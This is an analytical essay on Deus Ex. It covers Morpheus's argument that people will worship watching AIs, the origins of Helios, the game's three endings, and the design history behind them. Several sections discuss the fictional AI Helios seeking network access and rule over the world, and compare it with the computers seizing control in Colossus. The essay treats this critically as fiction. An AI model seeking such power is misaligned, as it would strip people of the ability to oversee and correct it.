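In a popular version of this idea, Helios combines Daedalus's ability to find threats to order with Icarus's aim of building a new order. Helios then rejects Page because he is himself a threat. Fans infer this from how Helios behaves and cite no dialogue for it. The support for the part about Icarus is particularly thin. Icarus does look forward to a "New Age", but that was Page's phrase, and Page meant an age in which he was in charge. If Helios inherited Icarus's ambition, it must have lost Icarus's loyalty to Page.

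It may not be possible to divide Helios up this way. If Carter is right that Icarus was Daedalus with a few modifications, the two programs shared most of what went into Helios, and those parts could have come from either. The clearest differences would be the latest changes, Jacobson's weapons in one program and Page's improvements in the other. Each man was trying to win a fight between the two programs, and neither had designed his changes to work with the other's.

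## Why does Morpheus say that people will worship what watches them?

In Paris, before he connects Daedalus to Icarus, Denton can visit a third AI, Morpheus. It is the prototype for Daedalus and is kept in a locked room in Morgan Everett's house. Everett left the door code, 8001, in a note telling his ally Beth DuClare that she and Morpheus would have "many interesting things to discuss." The plot doesn't require the visit.

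According to the Deus Ex Wiki, Everett used Morpheus as a parlour trick. Guests could ask it about themselves or anything else, and its projected face was supposed to disarm them. Morpheus treats Denton as another guest and reads out his file, which lists no ancestors. "The unplanned organism is a question asked by Nature and answered by Death," it tells him, adding that he is another kind of question. This is literally true, because Denton was created in a laboratory. His cloning record at Area 51, reproduced in the annotated text of *Deus Ex*, gives an "assigned birth date" twenty-five years before his creation.

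### The argument

Denton says he isn't amused. Morpheus replies that people enjoy being watched, and that it has recorded them smiling as it tells them who they are. Denton thinks those people don't understand the dangers. Morpheus answers that the "need to be observed and understood was once satisfied by God", and that data-mining software can now satisfy it.

Denton grants that surveillance can produce fear and obedience, but he doubts that it can produce reverence. Morpheus answers that reverence was always secondary: "God and the gods were apparitions of observation, judgment and punishment." When Denton says that nobody will worship a program peering at them through a camera, Morpheus replies that "the human organism always worships". It says people worshipped gods first, then fame, and will next worship the self-aware systems they have built to watch and judge everyone. Denton objects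 that Morpheus underestimates how much people love freedom. Morpheus insists that people want to be judged, and that groups and civilization would be impossible if they didn't. It predicts that humans will soon build their own God, and says it was made to assist them.

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People need someone to observe, understand and judge them.
2. Gods used to meet this need, and later fame did.
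3. People worship whatever meets the need.
4. Self-aware surveillance systems can now meet it, and can do so for everyone.
5. People will therefore worship self-aware surveillance systems.

Morpheus's argument depends on people worshipping whatever meets their need to be observed, though Morpheus never quite says so. The argument's claims about people are much shakier than its claim about technology. Sheldon Pacotti, the lead writer, recalls in Vice's *2000s Cyberpunk Adventure Deus Ex Really Did See the Future Coming* that he found a database of all human activity quite plausible.

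### Who enjoys being watched?

Morpheus's evidence that people enjoy being watched is its visitors' smiles, which come from a very odd sample. Morpheus is cut off from the network in a private house, where it meets guests of the Illuminati's leader. They know their host, can choose what to ask, and can leave when they get bored. People enjoy having their fortunes told under much the same conditions, but that doesn't mean they would enjoy a stranger reading their mail.

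In October 2015 the Cato Institute, an American think tank, held a panel called "The Feeling of Being Watched", at which three victims of surveillance described their experiences. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Surveillance on the Victims*, found it "very powerful and moving" to hear what living under that constant threat was like. Three people invited to discuss the harm are no more typical than Everett's guests, but Morpheus's claim is about human beings in general, so it has to account for them too.

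The game has a better example, in an e-mail from a schoolgirl called Lin Zhao to her father, whose freighter is carrying the virus to New York. She is practising her English and reports that her teacher thinks she is almost the best in the class. She then mentions that some nice men came to see her at school. They said they were her father's friends and would come and get her if there was ever a problem. Her mother "didn't seem to like that". In another message, a Chinese official refers to Walton Simons's implied threats against the family, so the visit was probably one of those threats.

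Lin wants her father to notice her. She knows him, and she can ask what he thinks and correct him if he gets it wrong. She can't do any of this with the men, who are interested in her because they can use her to control her father. She liked the men because she believed they were friends. Morpheus could point out that she liked them, but her mistake illustrates Denton's point about people who don't understand the dangers.

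Gods and the audiences of famous people have more in common with Lin's father than with the men at her school. Believers usually think that their god cares about them and hears their prayers. Famous people have often sought out an audience, and can see at least some of it. A hidden surveillance system offers neither relationship. Even Morpheus collects personal data through "one-way data portals", according to the official strategy guide.

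Morpheus first describes a need to be "observed and understood", but when Denton doubts that surveillance inspires reverence, it switches to observation, judgment and punishment, leaving out understanding. The authorities observed, judged and punished the Portland girl who talked about making a bomb, but if her parents were right about the novel, nobody had understood her. A system can therefore observe, judge and punish people without meeting their need to be understood.

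Everett seems less sure than Morpheus that everyone likes scrutiny. He writes in his notebook that Morpheus has been moody. He considers testing it but is "strangely reluctant" because Morpheus might find the experience "unpleasant". He can't ask Morpheus what is wrong either. Although Morpheus tells Denton that it knows "everything that can be known" about him, it can't explain its own mood, because simulating itself would take a system orders of magnitude more complex.

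### Obedience is not worship

When Denton says that surveillance inspires only fear and obedience, Morpheus partly agrees. If gods were mainly observers who punished people, then worshipping them meant little more than obeying someone who could see you and hurt you. On that definition Morpheus is probably right about surveillance systems, but the prediction is not very interesting, because police forces already know that people behave differently when an officer is watching. To predict devotion, Morpheus would have to show that fear turns into devotion.

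A note at Area 51 describes something close to what Morpheus predicts. The writer is a terrified worker who appears to have lost his mind and is hiding from monsters made by Bob Page's Universal Constructor. He writes that "Page is God", "the God we made", and that nobody can hide from him or his creatures. He hopes that Page may someday forgive him and remake him in the machine. The worker has come to worship a power that he helped to build and that is now hunting him.

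Fear can also lead people to attack a godlike power. The game's levels contain extracts from *The Man Who Was Thursday*, a 1908 novel by G. K. Chesterton. In one, the hero, Syme, admits that he is afraid of a man and swears for that reason to find him and hit him in the mouth. He would pull the man down even "if heaven were his throne and the earth his footstool".

Even if Morpheus is right that everyone will end up worshipping the system, that wouldn't show that the system deserves it. The worker at Area 51 worships Page. Morpheus mostly sticks to prediction, but it goes further when it calls God "a dream of good government". It seems to mean that people imagined a ruler who saw everything and judged fairly because they didn't have one, and that a machine could now do the job. But surveillance can make a ruler better informed without making it fairer. Majestic 12 could see nearly everything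 through Daedalus, and it still spread a plague.

Morpheus's claim that civilization comes from "a need to be assimilated into higher orders of structure and meaning" has a similar gap. An extract from Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, which also appears in the game, gives a different account. Paine complains that writers confuse society with government. He argues that people form societies because they need one another, and need governments because they also behave badly. They give up some of their property to protect the rest, and even the best government is "but a necessary evil". If Paine is right, people can accept a judge without longing for one, and may want as little judging as possible.

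### Navarre's case for surveillance

UNATCO defends surveillance without mentioning God. In the pamphlet credited to Anna Navarre, it justifies the cameras by arguing that watching every citizen frees people from danger.

Navarre's argument holds only if the danger is serious and the cameras reduce it, and a reader could check both. Morpheus thinks people would want something to watch them even in a perfectly safe world. Navarre's argument is therefore easier to test, and it fails badly within the story, because the people who control the surveillance system also made the Gray Death, the greatest danger to the public.

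The pamphlet also relies on a narrow idea of freedom. Paris under martial law has a curfew from ten at night until six in the morning, and anyone who breaks it risks a year in jail. Even if the curfew kept people safe, they couldn't go out for a walk at night. A rebel leader in the game, quoted by Kotaku Australia, asks whether life under surveillance is freedom. Silhouette warns Parisians about those who "would protect our safety by stealing our liberty." Navarre had reason to question this idea of freedom herself, since her own employers can kill her with a spoken phrase.

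Denton's remark about the love of freedom gets some support later, when the American president declares martial law and puts Simons in charge. Simons promises that it will "in no way" violate civil liberties. The governors of Colorado, Texas and California refuse to comply, and many military units desert. A general, Ed Garner, says he will not order potentially lethal measures against unarmed civilians because "our neighbors are not our enemies", and Simons relieves him of command. Garner's loyalty to people he regards as neighbours holds a group together without surveillance. But these people are resisting troops and emergency powers. Denton can't assume that they would also rise up against Echelon, since people may well tolerate a watcher they never notice, even if they can hardly worship it.

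### Page wants to be the god

Morpheus expects people to want a god above them, and Page tells Simons in the opening scene that he wants to be one. Page first says that "Aquinas spoke of the mythical City on the Hill" and promises that the city will soon be real. The line about gods follows, nearly whispered over a black screen. Players can easily miss who is speaking, but the script attributes the line to Page.

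Thomas Aquinas was a thirteenth-century theologian, but the city on a hill comes from the Gospel of Matthew. Jesus tells his followers that such a city "cannot be hidden", and that they should let other people see their good deeds. Page has this backwards. He intends to see everyone else while his own deeds stay secret, and the Aquinas protocol lets him do it. Believers would normally expect only God to know so much about them. (The choice of name may also owe something to Chesterton, who, as MobyGames points out, wrote a book about Aquinas.)

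Majestic 12 has the habits of a religious order, and occupies a cathedral in Paris. Its doctrine appeals to the need for assimilation that Morpheus describes, urging recruits to "give up vain individuality" and become part of something "glorious and strong". The cathedral's archivist willingly gave up his name and became Adept 34501. His superiors have ordered him to watch the cathedral and record everything that happens there. Yet he still pities the agent Gunther Hermann, and knows that this will keep him from rising beyond the Third Rank.

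Unlike the obedient archivist, Page wants everyone else to worship him. In *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination*, which lists *Deus Ex* among its keywords, Geraci argues that games can spread transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits. He writes that many transhumanists enjoy the freedom and power of virtual worlds. Page wants that power in his own world. Morpheus says that people will make their God with their own hands, but doesn't mention that whoever pays for the work may expect to own the result. The wiki takes the line as a hint of one of the endings, presumably the merger with Helios, which closes with Voltaire's remark about inventing God.

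The game's title shortens *deus ex machina*, Latin for "a god from a machine". In Greek theatre, as Bobbin Threadbare explains in the introduction to his *Deus Ex*, a crane lowered a god onto the stage to resolve the plot. The audience could see the crane. This slightly supports Morpheus's claim, because it suggests that people can accept a god's authority while seeing the machinery. But the audience accepted it only for the length of a play, and some, including Aristotle, complained even then.

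## What does each of the three endings offer, and what does it cost?

The last level takes place under Area 51, after Denton has redirected one of Bob Page's missiles at the base. Page had aimed it at Vandenberg and boasted that Gary Savage's group would soon be "a thin, gray smudge", a line The Cutting Room Floor reproduces. Page survives underground, where his technicians are preparing to connect him to Helios. Few of the base's ordinary soldiers are left. According to a report in the annotated text of *Deus Ex*, Majestic 12's advance team regarded all troops outside its own ranks as "a security liability" to be killed on sight.

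GameBanshee's *Merge with Helios AI* maps Sector 4 as three floors arranged around Page. Each floor has a Universal Constructor that keeps replacing whatever the player kills. The top floor has robotic spiders, the middle one has grey, alien-looking creatures from a laboratory, and the bottom one has two kinds of engineered predator. The player can stop the supply by turning a giant dial in the constructor's room. Few characters are left to talk to, and almost all of them want something from Denton.

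*Deus Ex (video game)*, an encyclopedia article, describes Tracer Tong, Morgan Everett and Helios contacting Denton one after another. All three want Page stopped, but each asks Denton to do something different. *Deus Ex Alternate Conversations Guide* (crazyrabbits, 2015), a catalogue of the game's optional dialogue, records that Denton's brother Paul comes to discuss the choice just before Sector 4. If Paul is dead, Savage comes instead and speaks most of the same lines.

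The three also argue with Denton as he works. Everett urges him to think again if he starts on either of the other plans. If he shuts down Page's generators, Tong tells him he is wasting time, and if he is about to destroy the base, Helios asks him to reconsider.

### Merging with Helios

Helios doesn't want to wait for Page. "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world", it tells Denton in dialogue transcribed in PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision*. It also argues that it is fit to rule, and it asks Denton to open the network to it and then join it.

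GameBanshee considers this the easiest of the endings. Denton climbs down a ladder and finds the code for an Aquinas substation on a datapad beside a dead body. Julia, the worker who broke into Helios's archive, gave the same code in a message to her lover Alain, so the body may be his. An explosion fills the substation with deadly electricity, and Denton needs a protective suit to reach the terminal inside. He uses passwords from Helios to release the uplink locks and start the main router. He walks back to Sector 3, takes a lift to the top of the Aquinas hub and steps out onto a catwalk, where Helios is waiting. Page had asked for four fusion generators for his own connection, and his technicians still wanted hours of tests.

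In the closing scene Denton talks to Helios, agrees to merge, and becomes what the Deus Ex Wiki calls an "omniscient, objective, absolute ruler". The screen then shows a line from Voltaire: "If there were no god, it would be necessary to invent him." It comes from his 1768 poem defending belief in God, which he thought useful partly because it might restrain the powerful. He later warns kings who oppress the innocent that there is an avenger in heaven. Helios would be both king and god, so nobody would be left to punish it if it oppressed people.

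The merger ending predates the plot of the finished game. According to the wiki, Denton could merge with an AI called Adam aboard a space station named Helios in an early version, *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*.

It isn't clear how much of Denton would be left. The wiki's summary treats him as the ruler, with Helios as the source of his power. Helios says "we", which could mean two partners or one new mind. But it mentions "human understanding" alongside "network access" as something it needs to govern, and it doesn't promise Denton the final say. PC Gamer lists this as a drawback, asking how much control the AI will give him.

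Tom Francis, the magazine staff member who chose this ending, was more hopeful. He reasoned that desire was the only thing he had that Helios couldn't get from its databanks. Helios was sentient enough to want something but didn't know what, so it needed him to work out what was good and bad. If Francis is right, Denton's values would steer the merged ruler. But Helios asks for understanding, which is different from values. Page, for example, understood desperate people very well and used this against them.

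The game's one earlier merger is between Daedalus and Icarus. Neither speaks to Denton separately afterwards, and even their creators' former colleagues can only guess what survived of each. That suggests Denton might not remain a distinct person either, although two versions of the same program may mix more thoroughly than a program and a man.

The closing scene does little to show which of the two is in charge. Helios usually scatters the word "yes" through its sentences, which might have helped a player tell, but the habit disappears in this scene. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex* lists this among several inconsistencies in the endings. Fans often explain these by assuming that the studio made the scenes before the rest of the game was finished, but the page cites interviews in which Warren Spector said the introduction and endings were the last things the team made.

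The merger has solid advantages. Page loses the machine he was about to join, the network keeps running, and somebody able to process all its traffic can use it to move food and medicine. In exchange, everyone lives under a ruler who can hear everything they say. Francis argued that "only two things can go wrong with a dictator - stupidity or evil", and that Helios wasn't stupid and he wasn't evil. This leaves out ordinary mistakes, which clever and well-meaning people also make, and which somebody else can correct under most governments.

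### Bringing down the network

Tong wants Denton to blow up Area 51. In PC Gamer's transcript, he explains that the UN made the base the hub for all electronic communications decades ago, and that the Aquinas protocol has since given Page unlimited power to censor the media. Destroying the hub will end global communications. Denton says this "sounds like overkill". Tong answers that a worldwide network will always let somebody control the world, and that if it isn't Page, it will be Everett or Stanton Dowd, another Illuminati leader.

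When Denton objects that another Stone Age would hardly be an improvement, Tong says he has in mind "an age of city-states, craftsmen, government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens."

According to the wiki, Denton does this by cutting off the coolant to the base's antimatter reactors, disabling the failsafes and switching the reactors on. Majestic 12 soldiers appear in Sector 4 only if he chooses this plan. The job looks worryingly easy because the base's own engineers seem unsure about the cooling system. In the annotated text of *Deus Ex*, an engineer named Mac warns a colleague that the figures from the secondary cooling "don't look right", then admits that he is "just guessing at what right is."

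The explosion destroys Area 51, Page and Helios, and the world's networks shut down. In his last infolink message, Tong tells Denton that there will be no more infolinks or transmissions of any kind, and that people will start again and "live in villages". He asks Denton to "find us" if he survives, but doesn't say where. The scene doesn't show whether Denton gets out. (Tong's recording was originally two lines longer. According to the wiki, the text and audio of those lines are still in the game's files, but a command skips them.)

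The ending closes with a quotation from the Lebanese-American writer Kahlil Gibran: "Yesterday we obeyed kings and bent our necks before emperors ...". TV Tropes observes that the quotation and the music make this ending feel like the most optimistic of the three, then explains why it may not be.

#### What happens to the cure?

Tong spends much of the game helping to find a cure for the Gray Death, and TV Tropes objects that his plan would waste that work. Even if Vandenberg and its Universal Constructor survive, nobody could distribute the cure in time without the infrastructure that the explosion destroys.

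The game's documents make this objection stronger. In one e-mail, a doctor at the free clinic in New York reports that last week's supplies never came and asks a colleague what to expect. The clinic was already short of supplies while the network was running, and after the explosion he couldn't even ask for them. He might not be able to pay for them either, since the economy is close to purely electronic, according to Anna Navarre's pamphlet.

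If the doctor at the Centers for Disease Control was right about the death rates, a village of a thousand people could lose up to 100 to the plague and another 30 to 50 to other diseases. Tong might be one of them. In a note published by The Cutting Room Floor, a writer asked for him to sound fatigued and cough during the Paris missions because he has caught the Gray Death, although the finished game barely includes this.

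Tong could reply that a working network doesn't guarantee anyone a cure. Page's network was working while he withheld the vaccine from people he had infected. After the blackout, ships and lorries could still carry doses from Vandenberg, and somebody could deliver the instructions for making more by hand. But both would take far longer, which matters to people who are already ill.

It would be better to kill Page and distribute the cure before blowing up the hub, but the game doesn't offer Denton this option. Tong would probably refuse it anyway, since whoever ran the network in the meantime could secure it. To refuse, he would have to believe that this risk is worse than the deaths caused by acting at once, and he never compares the two in the dialogue that PC Gamer transcribes.

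TV Tropes suggests that Tong may have had another reason to hurry. By the time Denton reaches Area 51, Helios has already taken over Hong Kong and gone after the Triads, who are Tong's friends. The page also raises the possibility that Tong wants to strengthen China by wrecking the West's infrastructure. That is harder to believe, because a global blackout would also wreck Hong Kong's shipping business, which UNATCO values at ten trillion credits.

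#### Would the villages govern themselves?

Even if enough people survive, small communities won't necessarily be free. Something like one of Tong's villages already exists in the tunnels under New York, where homeless people live together and a man named Kevin negotiates for them. Curly, a resident whose diary appears in part in *Deus Ex*, knows who makes the decisions, understands the reasons and can disagree with them, which is what Tong wants for everyone. But the community can't keep out anyone better armed. When the NSF arrives with guns, Kevin lets its fighters use the tunnels because his people have no quarrel with anyone, and the fighters set up a perimeter in the shanty town and take hostages in the station.

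Tony Ellis of PC Gamer thought only someone with a "terminally naive grasp of human nature" could expect a dark age to make society more equal. His colleague John Walker chose Tong's plan because he wanted equality and believed the network was too deeply tied to the conspiracy for any other remedy to work.

Walker's argument depends on the network staying down. TV Tropes estimates that people could rebuild it within a few years or decades. If so, Tong's blackout would last long enough for the plague to kill people the cure could have saved, but perhaps not long enough to stop somebody from taking control of the next network.

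### Ruling with the Illuminati

Everett wants Denton to kill Page and leave everything else alone. The Cutting Room Floor reproduces a line, written for players who miss his main conversation, in which he warns Denton not to trust Tong because the point is to "preserve the power apparatus". In PC Gamer's transcript, he says Helios and the power station "can be made to serve us". When Denton asks whether it's time to end the tyranny for everyone, Everett replies that "there's such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy."

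Denton has to shut down the four blue fusion generators that keep Page alive and then pull what the wiki calls the Infusion Control Switch. In the closing scene, he and Everett discuss their plans for a world that the Illuminati now rule unopposed. Denton has agreed to rule the world with Everett's "Organization", yet he doesn't seem to know that it is the Illuminati, whom he has been dealing with since before he reached Paris. TV Tropes counts this as another continuity error.

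The quotation, "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven," is from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Satan says it after God has thrown him out of heaven, putting a brave face on his defeat. It is a strange motto for a conspiracy that means to rule with compassion, because it implies that the world will still be hell under its rule.

In a note to her daughter in *Deus Ex*, Everett's ally Beth DuClare calls him "a calculating man, not without compassion but still dangerous." Everett keeps Lucius DeBeers, the oldest living member of the Illuminati, in a tank in his house and does not intend to revive him. In another note, he tells an assistant not to warm the tank by more than a degree, "as I don't want him thawing out." Denton would be joining Everett as a partner, and he has already seen how Everett treated DeBeers, an earlier partner.

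The Illuminati's agents can be just as polite when they do much worse things. Before Ridley sabotaged the undersea laboratory, he wrote to one of its staff to apologise, telling her that her "necessary sacrifice will be for a higher cause." Everett might say that desperate circumstances forced the Illuminati into this and that they would behave better once they had won, but Denton has only his word for it.

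PC Gamer makes a more generous case for secret rule than the game does, arguing that voters choose the most appealing demagogue while educated people behind the scenes have steadily reduced crime and improved education. The game's newspapers from the 2050s don't support much of this. New York has walled off parts of the city from one another, and more than 15,000 young people a year serve sentences in "good behavior" camps. Everett could blame Majestic 12, but Page was his protégé and got his start through the Illuminati's way of choosing leaders.

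Ellis chose Everett's plan because he wanted "human beings to control human destiny". He supported this with Orson Welles's famous speech from the 1949 film *The Third Man*, in which Italy under the murderous Borgias produced Michelangelo while peaceful Switzerland produced only the cuckoo clock. Welles's character is a racketeer who made his money from diluted penicillin, so he is a questionable authority on whether to leave a few clever men in charge of the medicine.

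Still, Everett's plan does the least immediate damage of the three. Page dies, the power stays on, and the constructor at Vandenberg can start making a cure that ships and planes can deliver. But the Illuminati would decide who received it first, the same kind of power Page used when he bribed a senator with a place on a priority list.

### How the three compare

| | Merger with Helios | Collapse of the network | Rule by the Illuminati |
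|---|---|---|---|
| **Who rules?** | Denton and Helios, joined | Whoever takes charge of each town or village | Everett, Denton and their colleagues, in secret |
| **Who can remove the ruler?** | Nobody peacefully; a saboteur might destroy the base | The neighbours, if they are strong enough | Other members of the Illuminati |
| **Can anyone reverse the choice?** | Perhaps, if the merged ruler agrees | People can rebuild the network but not bring back the dead | Yes in principle, because the base and Helios survive |
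| **What happens to the network?** | It keeps running under the ruler's control | It stops everywhere | It keeps running under the Illuminati's control |
| **Who consented?** | Denton and Helios | Denton and Tong | Denton, Everett and Dowd |

In a newspaper column in *Deus Ex*, Dave Wary describes another way of removing a ruler. When he was eight, the other children on his block elected him King of the World. He immediately banned further elections and reserved the throne for his descendants. When they told him he couldn't do that, he answered, "Yes I can. I'm King." They used rocks to depose him while a girl named Gretchen held him down.

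Tong's villagers would at least know where their king lived, whereas the Illuminati's subjects wouldn't know they had one. Everyone would presumably find out about Helios, but simple weapons wouldn't be much use against it. Somebody could try to overload the reactors, but Helios guards the base with robots, and JC Denton, the only person known to have got past them, would now be part of Helios.

Everett's plan is the easiest to reverse. After Page's death the reactors and Helios are still there, so Denton could in theory change his mind and carry out one of the other plans. He can't merge with Helios after destroying it, and after a merger he may no longer be able to decide for himself. (The sequel gets round this by having him do all three.) If Denton were unsure, he would have a good reason to start with Everett's plan, but Everett would use the time to make himself harder to remove.

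None of the endings restores a government that people can elect, question and dismiss. Such governments still exist in the game, but they work badly. The American president has defied Congress three times in a year, and a member of a mailing list complains that "Rule by executive order is now the norm." Many state governors have refused to accept martial law, but nobody suggests that Denton should go to them. The UN has a proposal for "one-world democracy", but it appears in a pamphlet by the director of UNATCO, which is a reason to distrust it.

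Denton could kill Page without going on to rule in secret. He could shut down the generators, refuse Everett's offer, and publish the century of secret files in Helios's archive, leaving voters and courts to deal with the people named in them. This might fail, since the Illuminati would still exist and many of the officials involved would be corrupt. But it is at least as practical as asking the whole world to live in villages. In the game, Denton can shut down the generators, but the ending then shows him making plans with Everett.

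In each ending, two or three parties agree to a new order for everyone on Earth, and Denton makes the final decision. Only Paul or Savage advises him without either seeking power or offering him a position. He has some excuse for not consulting more widely, because Page is only hours from merging with Helios, and the Aquinas protocol lets anyone with the key rewrite messages in transit, so a referendum held over that network would be worthless. A merged Denton and Helios could hold one later, but Everett's government depends on the public not knowing about it, and Tong would have destroyed the means of counting a worldwide vote.

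Denton's own qualifications are unusual. The fan who annotated the texts in *Deus Ex* concludes from the cloning records that he is at most a couple of years old, and that Majestic 12 accelerated his growth and gave him false memories.

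## Why did the designers leave the decision to the player?

In 1994, Warren Spector pitched a hostage-rescue game called *Troubleshooter* to his employer, Origin. It had no AIs, and the player would not have made any decisions about the future of mankind. Each mission would last ten to thirty minutes. Spector compared the game to a flight simulator, except that "it's just you, on the ground, with a gun." Players could already have chosen their methods, such as talking a madman into surrendering, crawling in through the sewers or shooting.

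That question dates from Spector's first proposal for *Shooter*, in 1997. In this version the villain, Adam, is a man who controls a group of augmented agents through devices in their heads. He plans to use them to crush the world's secret societies one by one, and then order mankind to obey or die.

Spector said he wanted to combine the best features of three films. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, conspirators brainwash a soldier into becoming an assassin, and in *RoboCop*, a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine. Both influenced Denton. The third film was *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

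### The debt to *Colossus*

In *Colossus*, the American government gives a supercomputer sole control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar one, called Guardian. The two link up, use the missiles to force both governments to obey them, and promise to end war, famine and disease under their rule.

Adam's ultimatum closely resembles the one in Colossus's final broadcast, where the computer tells people to obey and live or disobey and die. Spector had apparently borrowed a computer's speech for a human villain. By November 1997 the villain was a computer again. The pitch for *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, reproduced in The Cutting Room Floor's *Prerelease:Deus Ex*, describes "a mysterious, soulless machine" that offers to end war, poverty, hunger and disease "at a terrible price". This is presumably the AI version of Adam, with whom Denton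 could merge aboard the space station Helios.

The finished game keeps much of the film. In both stories, people connect two powerful computers for their own purposes, and the computers join into something that neither side controls and that wants to run the world. But Colossus and Guardian come from opposing governments, whereas Icarus is a modified copy of Daedalus. Colossus also rules by threatening cities and needs nobody's permission, so the film ends in defeat, with its designer, Forbin, able only to refuse to accept its rule. Helios needs somebody to open the network and wants Denton to join it, so the game can make the same moment a decision in which Denton may agree, refuse or blow it up.

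The decision was originally going to take place in space. Wawro (2016), in *Annotated version of an original Deus Ex design doc surfaces*, notes that the early plan set the third act on a space station. The lead designer told PC Zone magazine, in a remark quoted in GameBanshee's *Deus Ex Scratched Ending*, that he hadn't wanted Area 51 because he "didn't find it that interesting." He had imagined a moon base, a rocket to a crumbling International Space Station, and then a shuttle to a luxury station resembling the *Titanic*. According to The Cutting Room Floor, the team dropped the crumbling station because it was too similar to *System Shock*. Spector had worked on that earlier game, which was about a hostile AI on a space station. The name Helios seems to have passed from the luxury station, or another like it, to the AI.

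It is hard to establish who replaced Adam with Daedalus, Icarus and Helios, or when. Spector gave many of his design documents to the University of Texas, but most of the collection is not public. The Deus Ex Wiki lists fifteen dated versions of the design document. Readers can see much of the November 1997 version, excerpts from the February 1998 version and all of the last one, from December 1999. From the 22 months between February 1998 and December 1999, they can see only two cover pages.

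### What changed when Pacotti arrived

Sheldon Pacotti joined in 1999, when the characters already had names and detailed histories. His job was to turn Spector's and Harvey Smith's plans into scenes and dialogue. Smith told Rock Paper Shotgun that Pacotti "rewrote it in this voice" that perhaps nobody else could have managed. Pacotti credits Smith with "a big input on that final, tight storyline," saying that Smith took the whole story home and came back with a draft.

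Pacotti says he is a very political writer drawn to revolutions. He borrowed books about the National Security Agency from Spector's library, and says that any allusions to Michel Foucault probably came from him. Foucault, a French philosopher, used the panopticon as his model of how surveillance controls people, so Bob Page's password, "panopticon", may be one such allusion. Robin Todd remembers Pacotti being keen on "the conspiracy and socialist angle", while Todd was reading a lot of cyberpunk, which is science fiction about computer networks and the corporations that control them. The AIs fit both interests because they are machines that somebody owns.

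Todd, not Pacotti, wrote the opening and closing scenes. This may explain some continuity errors in the endings better than the fans' theory that the studio made those scenes early. A different writer could easily have forgotten that Helios scatters "yes" through its sentences, or that Denton already knew about the Illuminati.

### Keeping all three endings open

Spector's interest in letting players make the story went back to 1978, when he played in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* run by the science-fiction author Bruce Sterling. He wanted to recapture the way its story had grown out of what the players did. He said the two words people used most often while making *Deus Ex* were "choice" and "consequence".

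Nothing the player does earlier in Deus Ex closes off any of its endings. Smith said he didn't want to trap players on a route because of decisions they might not have understood when they made them. If the game had treated sparing Juan Lebedev, the NSF's leader, as a vote for small self-governing communities, a player who spared him simply because he had surrendered might have discovered many hours later that this had ruled out merging with an AI that didn't exist when they made that choice.

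The writers also made sure that players heard the arguments. Pacotti recalls that if a player killed a character too early, a datacube on the ground would supply the next mission. Similarly, players who skip Morgan Everett's main conversation still get his case in a fallback message, which The Cutting Room Floor reproduces.

Deus Ex prepares players for the politics of its three endings from the start, though many people remember the endings as a last-minute surprise. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* calls that view "complete nonsense", although its writer had shared it before replaying the game. In a passage reposted in GameBanshee's *Is Deus Ex Still the Best Game Ever?*, he argues that the game has been building up the reasons for each choice "since the very first moment", as characters debate meritocracy, dictatorship and feudalism. The game does much less to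 prepare players for the merger, because Helios doesn't exist until Denton reaches Vandenberg, and players can finish the game without ever finding Morpheus.

Spector's own standards make this a bigger problem. He wrote that choice is irrelevant "without real, predictable consequences", and he set the game in something like the real world so that players could use common sense to predict them. Players know roughly what will happen if they fire a gun in a crowded room, but they have no such knowledge about merging with an AI, so they have to rely mostly on what Helios tells them.

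Another drawback of keeping the endings open is that Denton's record doesn't matter. Helios has an archive of almost everything, yet it will accept a Denton who has killed bystanders as readily as one who has spared everybody. Players can also undo the decision by loading a saved game, and can watch all three endings in one evening. They already reloaded to undo smaller choices. Steve Powers, a level designer, left a packed lunch on a security guard's desk with a note from the guard's child, hoping he would enjoy the sandwich. Players would shoot the guard, read the note and reload.

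The sequel took this freedom further. In a 2011 interview titled *Deus Ex*, Pacotti said its players could switch employers so freely that "you're just white noise". In the original game, Denton can switch between plans in much the same way, but only at the very end, after the game has given him a brother, a boss and a job to lose.

Leaving decisions open also seems to have suited Spector's temperament. John Romero recalls that Spector would let people work on conflicting ideas for a while and then choose the best with the team. For much of the project, two rival groups of designers were called Design Team A and Design Team 1, presumably so that neither had to be second. Smith says that his colleagues have "lovingly ribbed" Spector for not wanting to make a difficult decision about the two groups. Ricardo Bare, another level designer, finds this ironic because the game is remembered for forcing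 players to decide.

### The ending with Page

For lack of time, the team dropped an ending in which Page won because Denton either joined him or died. Shacknews' *Deus Ex Interview* announced an interview in which several developers answered questions about unused endings for the fan site DeusEx-Machina.com. Pacotti remembers Spector asking the publisher for three more months and promising the game of the year in return. The publisher refused, but Spector delivered something close to that.

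If Denton dies in the released game, the player reloads and tries again. With the missing ending, his death could have had consequences, and the player would have seen the world Page had been promising since the opening scene. This wouldn't have broken Spector's rule against forced failure, which was about defeats that players can't prevent. The version in which Denton joins Page would have mattered more to the final choice, because the player could have accepted Page's offer of power.

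### How neutral is the choice?

Spector said in interviews for the game's 25th anniversary that he hadn't wanted to put his own politics into it. "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant", he says in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*. He thinks anyone who wants to make a statement should make a film or write a book. The studio similarly wrote in its guide for testers, reproduced in *Deus Ex*, that the player alone can set things right, and only has to "figure out what 'right' means".

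Spector's colleagues remember the project's politics differently. Bare was in his mid-twenties and "definitely wasn't thinking on that level", because he was so pleased to be making a shooter that was also a role-playing game. Smith, who had left school without knowing the political left from the right, calls the period his political awakening. He remembers people saying that one person can only be a billionaire if millions live in poverty, and Pacotti then giving historical examples. Austin Grossman believes most of the political thinking came from conversations between Pacotti and Spector.

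These memories are compatible. Bare joined for the last year and a half and took over half-built levels, so he could easily have missed the arguments. Spector could have enjoyed debating politics and still not wanted the game to announce a winner. The game mostly avoids doing so. Players who choose Helios, Tong or Everett all finish the game, and no score or message marks their choice as wrong. The closing quotations are slightly less neutral, since only Everett's ending has a motto from Satan.

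The designers didn't grade players' answers, but they still influenced them, as Smith realised. He recalls the team discussing whether there is bias in a game that sends players to kill enemies without questioning the order. "And of course, there is", he says. The final choice is biased too, because the designers decided which three futures players could have and who would argue for them. A player who thinks that Page should rule, or that voters should, cannot act on that opinion.

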